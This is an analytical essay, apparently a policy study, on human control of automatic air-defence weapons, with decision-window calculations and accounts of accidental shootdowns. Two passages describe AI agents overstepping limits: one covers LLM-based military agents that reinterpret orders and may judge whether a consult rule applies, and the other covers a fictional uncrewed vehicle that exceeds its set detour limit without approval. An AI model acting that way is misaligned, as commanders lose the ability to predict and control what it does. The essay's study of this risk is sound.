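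Defenders of preset control can reply that settings should expire. The gun might return to standby after an hour unless the captain renews the order. This reduces the risk if somebody checks the traffic before each renewal and sometimes refuses. Automatic renewal doesn't reduce it, and in the worked example 720 automatic renewals still add up to 0.144 expected wrong engagements. Suppose half of all harmless aircraft pass during the same four hours each day. A captain who keeps the gun off during those hours halves the risk and gives up a sixth of the coverage, although an enemy who notices the pattern will attack then.

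This reply is a partial concession to the other side, because it depends on a person who keeps paying attention, though over hours rather than seconds. It also fits the ICRC's view that instructions issued before an attack are not enough on their own.

### Profiles that nobody wrote

If a weapon uses machine learning, the user may not know what a setting means even when choosing it. The ICRC considers such weapons likely to have unpredictable effects. It believes those whose functioning can change after an attack begins are likely to be indiscriminate by nature, and so already illegal.

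Developers can partly answer this objection by freezing the model before use. The weapon then stops learning, but its errors remain hard to foresee.

How designers connect the model to the gun matters more. Suppose a track must first pass fixed tests of speed and heading, and a learned recogniser can then only withhold fire. The recogniser cannot add wrong engagements to those the tests alone would allow. At worst, it makes the gun ignore some real missiles. If the recogniser can instead declare a target that the fixed tests would have rejected, it can add wrong engagements, and the crew is relying on an error rate that it may have no good way to estimate. The ICRC's concern therefore applies much more strongly to a drone that finds tanks by their appearance than to an anti-missile gun whose recogniser can only withhold fire.

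### AI agents that interpret the mission

Software that works out for itself what an order requires poses a more radical problem. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) examines agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These agents turn an instruction into a plan, carry it out using other software and sensors, check the results and revise the plan.

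Davidovic argues that four features make these agents attractive to armed forces and also move judgement away from people. They take initiative, for instance by redirecting a sensor without asking. They interpret messy information and loosely worded orders. They divide a goal into sub-goals, so an order to maintain air superiority over a sector becomes a changing list of surveillance, identification and interception tasks. They also remember earlier events, so they may respond differently to two situations that look identical to a commander. Even if engineers write a firm rule about when the agent must consult a person, the language model may determine whether the rule applies.

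Giving an AI agent orders in ordinary words undermines preset control, because the agent has to work out the real limits itself and may work them out differently an hour later. The minimum speed on a Phalanx, by contrast, is a number that the computer compares with a target's measured speed.

Davidovic is mainly concerned with software that combines sensor data and manages a battle, not with the weapon that fires. To show why this software matters even when people make the final decision, Davidovic describes a police officer who tells a prosecutor about a suspect's gun but leaves out a solid alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but the officer's choice of evidence explains why an innocent person faces trial. Similarly, a captain might carefully set a gun's limits based on an AI summary that wrongly shows an empty sky.

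The argument is conceptual, and Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have gone with such agents. They intend to go further. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon promises agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later, its Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct groups of uncrewed vehicles in plain language.

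### Meaningful human command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, welcome the kind of delegation that worries Davidovic. They argue that "meaningful human control" suits remote-controlled machines but leads to micromanagement of anything more capable. The concept also depends on a communications link that an enemy can jam. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, a term they credit to a 2023 paper by Devitt. Devitt imagined commanders giving machines advance directives like those patients leave for their doctors.

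Hepworth and colleagues take as their model mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them decide how. The commander states an intent, sets constraints and accepts a level of risk. The subordinate, human or machine, then shows "disciplined initiative" by acting independently within that intent. They also argue that people remain accountable for what an autonomous machine does, because a chain of human decisions always leads to its deployment.

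The proposal is a reply to Davidovic's claim that outcomes become too remote from human intent. If a captain orders a lieutenant to hold a bridge, the order helps to explain what follows, even though the lieutenant chooses every detail. But an army has trained the lieutenant for years and can punish disobedience. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a basic principle of mission command, does not apply to machines, and that the commander can have only confidence in the machine's behaviour.

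Hepworth and colleagues give a fictional example of what they see as mission command working well. An uncrewed vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly concealed route and orders the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the way round adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but the message fails because the vehicle has entered a dead zone. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves this partway through.

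That is a reasonable view for an ambulance, but the same behaviour in a weapon would defeat the purpose of setting limits. If a gun could extend its own area by 7% because it could not reach the captain and calculated that the mission required it, the captain could no longer say beforehand what it might hit. Hepworth and colleagues say their approach aims to shape how a machine makes decisions, not to predict its actions. The ICRC would ban any autonomous weapon whose effects the user cannot predict, so the two positions are incompatible wherever the delegated task includes choosing what to attack.

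One way to reconcile them is to give an agent freedom over some tasks but no control over the limits on firing. Davidovic recommends guardrails that no language model interprets. On a ship, this could be a separate device between the agent and the gun that checks the target's position and speed, the time and the number of shots already fired, and blocks any shot outside the captain's settings. The device would need its own sensor data, because if it relied on the agent's report of what is in the sky, it would repeat the agent's mistakes.

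The Pentagon's directive also supports this approach, because it requires a weapon to end the engagement or request further instructions if it cannot keep to the intended time and area. When there is doubt, stopping is the safe response for most weapons, but a gun that is a ship's last defence against a missile may leave the crew with no protection if it stops when it reaches a limit.

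## The case for defences that fire faster than a person can react

Supporters of defences that fire faster than a person can react argue that a missile may hit while the crew waits for someone to decide whether to shoot. The missile has nobody aboard, and the lives at risk are the defenders'. In the inequality for a supervisor's veto, the harm from letting one missile through can be the loss of a ship, so a veto that blocks even a few correct shots can lead to more deaths than it prevents.

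Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, traces automated air defence to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, explains that Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, and the army's Patriot missile system have automatic modes to cope with raids that would overwhelm their operators. Unlike the hypersonic example in British policy, which is about speed, this argument is about numbers, since a crew might have time to judge any one missile in a raid but not all of them.

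An engagement also involves many steps besides the decision to fire. *Battle Group Operations* (Phillips, 1981) describes how a group of warships would respond to a missile launched from 100 nautical miles away and flying at three times the speed of sound. In under three minutes, the ships must establish a track, identify it as a target, assess the threat, decide whether to engage and choose which ship will fire. They must then send the order, lock on a radar, calculate a trajectory, launch an interceptor, guide it, check the result and fire again if it missed. Computers can do most of these steps very quickly, which leaves people more time to identify the target and decide whether to engage. Those two decisions need to be automated only if the remaining time is too short for people to make them.

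### Calculating the decision window

The decision window is the time between a usable track on an incoming threat and the last moment at which firing can still stop it. If *D* is the distance at which the ship detects the missile, *R* the distance at which the interceptor must hit it, *v* the missile's speed and *u* the interceptor's average speed, the window is

*W* = (*D* − *R*)/*v* − *R*/*u*

The first term is the missile's flight time from detection to the intercept point, and the second is the time the interceptor needs to get there. The formula assumes that the missile flies straight at the ship at constant speed, the radar produces a usable track immediately, the launcher fires without delay, and one shot is enough. Most of these assumptions give the crew more time to react than they would really have.

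The curve of the earth limits *D* for a low-flying missile. The radar horizon in kilometres is about 4.12(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂), where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. A ship's radar 25 metres above the sea can therefore detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres when it is about 30 km away. At 1,020 metres per second, or Mach 3, the missile reaches the ship 29 seconds later.

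Suppose the ship must hit the missile at least 5 km away, using an interceptor that averages 1,000 metres per second. The interceptor takes five seconds to get there, and the missile covers 5.1 km in that time. The ship must therefore fire by the time the missile is about 10 km away, which leaves about 19 seconds to decide.

The second example is a high-flying hypersonic weapon travelling at 2,400 metres per second. The ship detects it at 200 km and must hit it at 20 km with an interceptor that averages 1,200 metres per second.

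| | Low supersonic missile | High hypersonic weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to impact | 29 seconds | 83 seconds |
| Missile's distance when the ship must fire | 10 km | 60 km |
| Decision window for one shot | 19 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Decision window if the ship needs time for a second shot | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |

If the radar took four seconds to build a reliable track and the launcher two seconds to fire, the one-shot windows would shrink to 13 and 52 seconds.

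The low missile flies at less than half the speed but gives the crew only a third as much time, because the horizon hides it until it is close. The British ministry's hypersonic example is therefore not necessarily the hardest case for a human supervisor. A crew might have nearly a minute to judge a hypersonic weapon that its radar detects at long range, and much less for an older type of missile flying just above the waves.

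The last row of the table assumes that the crew wants time to see whether the first interceptor has missed, which takes two seconds, and then fire another. The first interceptor must then meet the missile much farther out, so the ship has to launch it almost as soon as the radar detects the threat. Nobody can make a considered judgement in two or five seconds, so in these examples a crew that wants a second shot has to let the system fire the first one automatically or approve it in advance.

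### Why hypersonic weapons are still difficult

The 58-second figure depends heavily on the assumed detection range. A weapon flying at 20 km altitude is above the same radar's horizon from about 600 km away, and if the radar could track it from there, the window would be 225 seconds. But a ship's radar may not be powerful enough, and the weapon may fly lower. Congressional Research Service (2025) warns that most radars on the earth's surface cannot detect hypersonic weapons until late in flight, because the weapons fly too low to be in line of sight for long.

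The weapon is harder to intercept if it manoeuvres. If it turns at 2 *g*, twice the acceleration of gravity, it can move 2.7 km sideways during the interceptor's 17-second flight. A low supersonic missile making the same turn moves only about 250 metres during its interceptor's five-second flight. An interceptor can correct its course, but only within the limits of its speed and fuel.

The crew also needs longer to work out where the weapon is going. The Congressional Research Service notes that hypersonic glide vehicles, which rockets boost to high speed before they glide to their targets, make it harder to predict the target and direct interceptors. Suppose the crew cannot tell whether the weapon is heading for their ship until it is 100 km away. The ship must still fire by the time the weapon is 60 km away, so the crew has only about 17 seconds to act after learning that they are the target.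 Firing earlier would give them more time, but it might waste an interceptor on a weapon heading elsewhere.

Each second of delay also loses more distance against a faster weapon. While a supervisor thinks for one second, the hypersonic weapon flies 2.4 km and the low missile about 1 km. The interception point moves towards the ship by less than that, about 0.8 km for the hypersonic weapon and 0.5 km for the low missile, because the interceptor has less far to fly. Ten seconds of thought about the hypersonic weapon therefore leaves the ship about 8 km less in which to try again.

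### Eight missiles at once

Suppose eight low supersonic missiles cross the horizon together and one officer must approve each shot. The officer takes five seconds per missile, which is less time than the West Point participants were given to identify an aircraft. After 19 seconds, the officer has approved three shots, and it is too late to stop the other five missiles at 5 km. The eighth approval would come after 40 seconds, 11 seconds after the missiles reached the ship. To approve all eight shots in time, the officer would have to spend no more than 2.4 seconds on each.

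Against eight hypersonic weapons with a 58-second window, the same officer could approve every shot with 18 seconds to spare. But if each decision took ten seconds, three of the eight would get through unopposed.

A navy could assign more officers, but they would have to avoid choosing the same target. Phillips points out that firing at the same target wastes ammunition and reduces how many attackers the group can engage. Phillips adds that a fleet might have to coordinate several dozen engagements at once. If eight officers each had to check what the others were doing, they would have less than 19 seconds left for judgement.

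One officer could instead approve fire on the whole raid with a single order, such as to engage everything inbound from the north above a certain speed. This keeps a human decision before the first shot and takes no longer than approving fire on one missile. But the officer would no longer judge each object, so an airliner among the tracks would be spared only if the target profile excluded it. Against a saturation attack, group approval is in effect control through operational parameters that the officer sets seconds before the engagement.

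Crews also want the chance of a second shot because interceptors can miss. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target, independently of the others. One shot at each of eight missiles stops all of them only 17% of the time. Firing again at any that survive raises that to 72%. The ship could get the same result by firing two interceptors at every missile straight away, which would preserve the 19-second window. However, it would use 16 interceptors, against an average of 9.6 if it waited to see which missiles survived. A navy with ammunition to spare can therefore gain some time for human judgement by firing more interceptors at once.

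### What current systems and new programmes leave to people

On an Aegis ship, operators choose the weapon, and the computer calculates the timing, intercept point and firing settings, according to Watermolen (2025) in *The shield of the fleet*, a US Navy article. The article also describes a level of automation that minimises dependence on operators and allows almost instant decisions to engage. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the split between operator and computer depends on the mode. According to a 2005 paper from NDIA, an American defence industry association, the ship's automated responses follow "doctrine", which here means rules that people enter before the fight. Work adds that a human activates the automatic mode and that both Aegis and Patriot can quickly return to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

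The US Navy has begun to prepare Aegis for hypersonic targets. Watermolen cites the Stellar Banshee test as evidence that Aegis can detect and counter them, although the ship tracked a real target and only simulated the engagement. The Pentagon is also developing the Glide Phase Interceptor, a missile meant to destroy a hypersonic weapon while it is gliding. Funding cuts delayed the programme by roughly three years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Boosts Funds for Hypersonic Interceptor to $1.3 Billion* (2026). In April 2026 the director of the Missile Defense Agency told Congress that another $475 million had reversed that delay by several years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *glide phase interceptor*. The Pentagon plans to integrate the interceptor with Aegis (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so the Aegis mode and doctrine will probably determine how much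 control people have over each launch.

Officials have been more explicit about people's role in Golden Dome, the planned American shield against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, which the Pentagon expects to cost $185 billion. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) quotes the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, as telling a conference in September that command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that the system can move towards more and more automation as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the programme, expect that a person will not have time to decide on each shot. Within seconds, the computer would have to match interceptors to missiles, leave some missiles for later layers of the defence and dismiss decoys.

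Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, said regional defence must move beyond isolated systems that depend on decisions at human speed. He described an automated network that could respond in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. The calculations above support automation that responds within a second or two, but they do not show much need for a response in milliseconds. A computer that took one second to respond would lose less than a kilometre of intercept distance in either example.

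Much of this is still unproven. The first large Golden Dome tests concentrated on command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). By August, the planned orbital interceptors, some of which would attack gliding weapons, had passed only the first of four competition stages, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. That stage covered designs and components, so nobody yet knows how well the interceptors will work in space.

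### What crews did in the Red Sea

Houthi forces in Yemen began firing missiles and drones at ships in late 2023, including the first anti-ship ballistic missiles used in combat. The destroyer USS Carney engaged Houthi weapons 51 times in about six months. Its captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, explained in *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024) how the crew responded to a ballistic missile. They checked whether it was inbound and whether the ship could reach it, then made sure nobody was on deck, where a launch could hurt them. The whole process took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds".

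Robertson's account shows that a trained crew can run through a short list of checks in about the time the calculations allow. But the crew had settled much of the response beforehand, and Robertson told Stancy in *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment* that they were carrying out "all of our pre-planned responses". The checks were also narrow. A ballistic missile dives steeply at several times the speed of sound, which no airliner does, so the crew had little need to debate what it was. Nine seconds might not be enough to judge a slower, level track that could be an aircraft.

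The deck check is an example of a task that a designer might overlook. A fully automatic launch could injure a sailor outside, even if the system had identified the missile correctly. The crew could prevent this by keeping everyone inside while automatic mode was on, but only if someone had anticipated the risk.

Many of these engagements protected merchant ships, so the people deciding whether to fire were not always in danger themselves. On 6 February 2024 the Houthis fired six anti-ship ballistic missiles, three of them at the bulk carrier Star Nasia, according to CENTCOM's *Iranian-Backed Houthi Terrorists conduct Multiple Anti-Ship Ballistic Missile Attacks* (2024). The destroyer USS Laboon shot one down, and an explosion near the Star Nasia caused minor damage. According to Janes, in April the British destroyer HMS Diamond shot down a ballistic missile that was probably aimed at the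 Yorktown, a merchant ship with 22 people aboard. The case for a fast response is just as strong when defending other ships, but those ships may be some distance away, so an escort has to cover a larger area in which it might meet harmless traffic.

In the closest call, on 30 January 2024, a Phalanx gun on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a cruise missile within a nautical mile of the ship, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). American destroyers had previously intercepted such missiles at eight miles or more, an official said in The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. At Mach 0.9, the missile would have been about six seconds from impact.

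The incident shows that a last layer of defence can save a ship when the outer layers fail and an operator has almost no time left to act. But it is incomplete evidence for automatic defence, because nobody has said publicly whether the gun was in automatic mode or why the ship's longer-range weapons did not stop the missile first.

### What crews did in Ukraine

The most direct evidence on automatic mode comes from Ukraine, although the weapons there defend cities. On 4 May 2023 a Patriot crew near Kyiv shot down a Kinzhal, a Russian air-launched hypersonic missile. The operator, identified only as Dmytro, told hromadske in *10 seconds to destroy a missile* that the crew has no more than ten seconds to turn on the radar, switch it to ballistic search, find the target and engage it. Sometimes the crew fires immediately after lock-on, leaving the operator "maybe one second to think". Dmytro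 credited the success to drilling until the actions became muscle memory.

In Dmytro's account a person still acts, but most of the judgement happened earlier, in training and in the decision to be ready for ballistic missiles. A crew that launches at lock-on reacts much as a machine would, only more slowly. Requiring someone with one second to think to press a button would add little human control over the shot.

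Twelve days later Russia fired a salvo at Kyiv from several directions. Colonel Serhii Yaremenko, who commanded the defending brigade, said that 16 ballistic targets, including six Kinzhals, arrived almost simultaneously and that most were aimed at the Patriot system. He told Romanenko (2023), in *Commander of anti-aircraft gunners tells how they shot down Kinzhal hypersonic missiles*, that the crew divided the targets by sector and destroyed them all. The Ukrainian Air Force instead counted 18 missiles, including six Kinzhals and nine cruise missiles, according to The War Zone's *Dozens Of Interceptors Fired As Kyiv Faced Most Complex Barrage Yet* (2023). *In first, Kyiv says shot down volley of Russian ‘hypersonic’ missiles* reports that two US officials said the attack had probably damaged a Patriot system but not destroyed it.

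Yurii Ihnat, the air force's spokesman, explained the result differently from the colonel. In Ukrinform's *Patriot system cannot be destroyed by Kinzhal single missile* (2023), he said that Patriot has manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes, and that the automatic mode let it shoot down targets "without human intervention, as it did last night". Both accounts can be true if the crew assigned the sectors and chose the mode, and the system then fired by itself. Supporters of preset control say such a defence should work this way, and it apparently did work against a salvo that the crew could not have handled by approving each shot.

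The result is weaker evidence about other hypersonic weapons because the Kinzhal cannot turn sharply. Modern War Institute's *Hypersonic Hype* compares it to a giant lawn dart. By late 2025 Russia had modified its missiles to manoeuvre more as they approached. Ihnat told Tyshchenko (2025), in *Ukraine's Air Force explains why Patriot systems have become less effective*, that this caused trouble because Patriot engages ballistic missiles in automatic mode, and it became harder for the system to calculate where to intercept them. Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from 37% in August 2025 to 6% in September.

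Those percentages understate how well Patriot performs where it is present. OSW (2025), a Warsaw research centre, notes that Russia aims many of these missiles at places with no Patriot nearby, where the chance of interception is close to zero. Over a longer period ending on 24 October 2025, Ukraine intercepted 227 of 939 Iskanders and Kinzhals (24%), according to RUSI's *Iskander*.

The figures for 2026 are worse, mainly because Ukraine has been running out of interceptors. In one night in July, it stopped none of 29 ballistic and other fast missiles, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine now struggles to intercept ballistic missiles, data show*. From September to November, it stopped 26 of an estimated 331, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). Removing people from the decision to fire would not have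 helped a battery with empty launchers. Faster reactions protect a defender only if it also has a radar covering the right direction and enough interceptors that can follow the target's turns.

Interceptors are scarce, so people also have to decide how to use them, which has little to do with identifying missiles. Dmytro's unit saves its interceptors for ballistic missiles and leaves slow drones to cheaper weapons. When there are more missiles than interceptors, somebody has to decide which places to leave undefended. A commander can set those priorities before the attack, but a computer in automatic mode will follow them even if the situation has changed.

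### Earlier warning from space

Critics of automatic defence can reply that better sensors would give people more time to react. The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Missile Defense* (2024) describes satellites with a wide field of view that would notice the weapon and cue others to track it precisely enough to direct an interceptor from the ground. The ship would no longer have to wait for the weapon to come within range of its own radar.

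In the hypersonic example, doubling the detection distance from 200 to 400 km extends the window from 58 seconds to 142. If eight weapons arrived together, an officer would have almost 18 seconds for each. If an aircraft or satellite could track the low-flying supersonic missile from 60 km, the window would grow from 19 seconds to 49, and an officer facing eight missiles would have about six seconds for each. Earlier warning could make individual approval realistic against high-flying weapons, but it would help much less against a low-flying raid.

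Satellite warning has other limits. If the enemy fires a hypersonic weapon from 100 km away and it accelerates almost at once, no satellite can give the crew much more than the 17 seconds that the distance allows. The ship also needs a working link to the satellites, which an enemy will try to jam. If the link fails, the crew must rely on the ship's own radar and has less time to react, so a navy that uses satellite warning still needs a plan for losing it.

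Operators have already seen some of this benefit. Dmytro said that American engineers had recently added tools that detect ballistic missiles earlier, giving the crew "a bit more than a few seconds" to react. That is an improvement on one second, but it leaves no time to consult anyone.

### Human approval for the outer layers

A navy could also require human approval for long-range shots and allow automatic fire only close to the ship. Fleets already defend themselves in layers. Phillips describes an outer zone that aircraft cover from 100 to 300 nautical miles, an area zone for missiles from 2 to 100 miles, and a self-defence zone within 5 miles. If a supervisor took too long to approve a long-range shot, the inner layers could still save the ship.

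However, trying to intercept a weapon farther away can leave less time. If the hypersonic weapon is detected at 200 km, trying to hit it at 60 km instead of 20 km cuts the window from 58 seconds to eight, because the interceptor has to launch much sooner. With detection at 600 km, the window for an intercept at 60 km is 175 seconds. Human approval for the outer layers is therefore practical only if the sensors reach well beyond the interceptors. The Glide Phase Interceptor would depend on the satellites for the same reason.

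The inner layer also protects the crew less than the outer one. A missile that breaks up a mile from the ship can still hit it with debris, and the gun has time for only one attempt. If supervisors often let the long-range deadline pass, the ship would rely on its weakest defence. The Gravely survived doing so once, which is too little evidence to plan on.

Another problem with this arrangement is that the automatic inner layer may shoot down an aircraft that the supervisor has refused to fire on. For example, the supervisor might identify a track 40 km away as an airliner, but the gun may still fire if the airliner keeps coming and fits the gun's profile. A Phalanx has its own radar and computer, so somebody has to pass the refusal on to the gun or switch it out of automatic. Layered approval protects aircraft only if a human decision to hold fire applies to every layer, which requires the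 ship's systems to identify each track consistently.

### A human decision to enable automatic mode

The most widely used solution is to let a person decide when to switch the weapon to automatic mode. The weapon can still respond quickly because the crew decides before the missile appears, and the crew can keep it in manual mode when harmless aircraft are around.

Crews can use more judgement when they make that decision early. A captain who enables the mode an hour before entering a dangerous strait can check the air traffic and set the limits. A Patriot crew that has ten seconds between the alert and the engagement may have to choose the mode under the same time pressure that made automatic fire necessary. Commanders can avoid this by tying the decision to earlier signs of attack, such as intelligence that the enemy is preparing its launchers.

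Enabling automatic mode too late can do as much harm as leaving it on too long. The Phalanx on the USS Stark was on standby when two missiles hit the ship, but keeping it in automatic mode for longer would have put harmless aircraft at greater risk. Guetlein's plan for Golden Dome involves the same choice on a national scale. If people approve every shot in peacetime and automation increases as the threat grows, a surprise attack would come when the system was at its slowest setting. The mode would then have to change within the first minutes of the attack, so officials would need to decide beforehand who may order the change and on what evidence.

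## What air-defence accidents show about supervisors and settings

Air defences have hit friendly and civilian aircraft both when a human supervisor was expected to stop a wrong shot and when preset limits were expected to prevent it. The inquiries that followed explain how the safeguards failed in each case, but they don't show how often the same safeguards worked.

### A Tornado taken for a missile

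Early on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait as it returned to its airfield. Both crew members died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry.

The battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its computer began to track the Tornado. The computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew challenged it through the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, but received no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

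The inquiry criticised the target profile. The computer's criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and were so broad that the Tornado met them simply by starting its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The identification checks failed on both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's encrypted IFF code, Mode 4, had passed a check on the ground, but there is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States. As a result, it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and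 its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The inquiry made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination of airspace use. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should cover every kind of failure. British liaison officers were to follow what the Americans did about the Patriot.

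The crew had a minute, about as long as the decision window for one shot at a high-flying hypersonic weapon in the earlier example. They used it to check for an IFF reply, but the computer had already treated the missing reply as a sign of a missile. The human check therefore repeated part of the machine's test and failed because of the same fault.

### An F/A-18 and an order to get ready

After the Tornado was shot down, Patriot commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, describes what happened next in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

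On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's control post, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 on its way back to its carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

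Experts disagree about what the computer had detected. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, says the Patriot was tracking White's aircraft as unknown and then misclassified it as a ballistic missile. Hawley says radar interference created a false track where there was no missile. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the target's expected position and picked up the F/A-18.

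What a supervisor could have done depends on which account is right. An E-3 early-warning aircraft had marked the F/A-18s as friendly, but the Patriot did not link its own track to the E-3's. CNA faults the operator for not following this information and not examining the track before giving the order, which led to a launch within seconds. If Hawley is right, the track did not represent the aircraft, and comparing it with the E-3's data might not have revealed the danger to White, though it might still have raised doubts about whether the missile was real.

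A Patriot operator can also abort an interceptor in flight. An army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so, because it judged that there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. The laboratory reached much the same view of the crews in its assessment, according to *Not by widgets alone* in Armed Forces Journal.

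This accident is awkward for both sides of the debate. Commanders had chosen a setting to preserve a human decision, and a person made that decision without realising, or remembering, that it would also fire the weapon.

### What the Defense Science Board recommended

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriots in Iraq engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight clear successes and one probable one. The board said heavy missile attacks would require the Patriot's largely automatic procedures. But in Iraq there were about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine threatening missiles, so the system was nearly always operating among friendly aircraft.

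The board recommended repairing Mode 4, which had also performed poorly in exercises, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft, and having air defences share their tracks. It also called for changes to software, displays and training to give Patriot operators more oversight and control. CNA later listed the lack of such corridors among several missed chances to prevent the F/A-18 accident well before anyone gave an order.

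The immediate response was much stricter. The US Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley argues that this effectively took the Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Iraq fired no more missiles that the batteries needed to stop, so nobody found out whether the restriction would have let missiles through.

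The army also began teaching crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar errors continued when tests departed from the script. Ukraine's use of automatic mode against the salvo at Kyiv in 2023 does not contradict that assessment, because almost everything approaching the battery that night was hostile.

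### Two captains who chose to fire

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer had largely correct data. According to the US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, its recordings showed an airliner climbing steadily along its assigned route and transmitting a civilian code.

The crew instead told their captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, and one operator associated it with a military code used by Iranian F-14 fighters. The inquiry thought this code had probably come from another aircraft at the airport, because the operator had left the IFF equipment pointed there after the airliner took off. The captain, who was also fighting Iranian gunboats, had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

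*Machine Failing* (2024) blames the software's developers more. It argues that contractors often hear from users too late to change a system's basic design, which leaves crews with confusing displays. This is plausible for Vincennes, where an operator had to compare successive altitude readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. But a better display would have helped only if somebody had looked at it and contradicted the report of a dive.

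The cruiser USS Gettysburg repeated some of these errors in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. It fired two missiles within about a minute at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which cites the navy's investigation. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile missed the other jet by one or two plane-lengths.

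Gettysburg's captain had taken the jets for Houthi cruise missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently and that the sailors on watch did not know it wasn't working. The data link that shares aircraft positions had gone down for about three hours that evening. The ship had also kept its radar coverage reduced until shortly before the engagements so that a helicopter could land. Observers on board believed all friendly aircraft were back on the carrier, and the crew labelled the two jets "unknown".

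People elsewhere in the carrier's group had a chance to intervene. The group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on one of the supposed missiles, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain still gave no order to hold fire. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators thought the admiral in command should have stopped the second shot.

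The investigation found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the accident. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that the investigation judged the captain's decision neither reasonable nor prudent and also faulted crew members for relying too much on the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasises the lack of joint training. Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. TWZ reports that the navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis combat system and started 15 training initiatives.

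### An operator who could not get an answer

On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq, a Revolutionary Guards air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iranian investigators reported that the unit had moved its launcher without properly realigning it, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore looked like a target approaching the capital.

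The operator reported the target, but the message did not get through. The operator then fired without the permission that the rules required. A Guards commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

This account comes from the Iranian government's investigation of its own forces, and Canada's forensic team criticised it as incomplete. The team also faulted Iran for leaving its airspace open to airliners while it expected an American counterattack. Closing the airspace would have protected the flight even with the launcher misaligned and the operator in a hurry.

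### Two Phalanx accidents and a mistake over Kuwait

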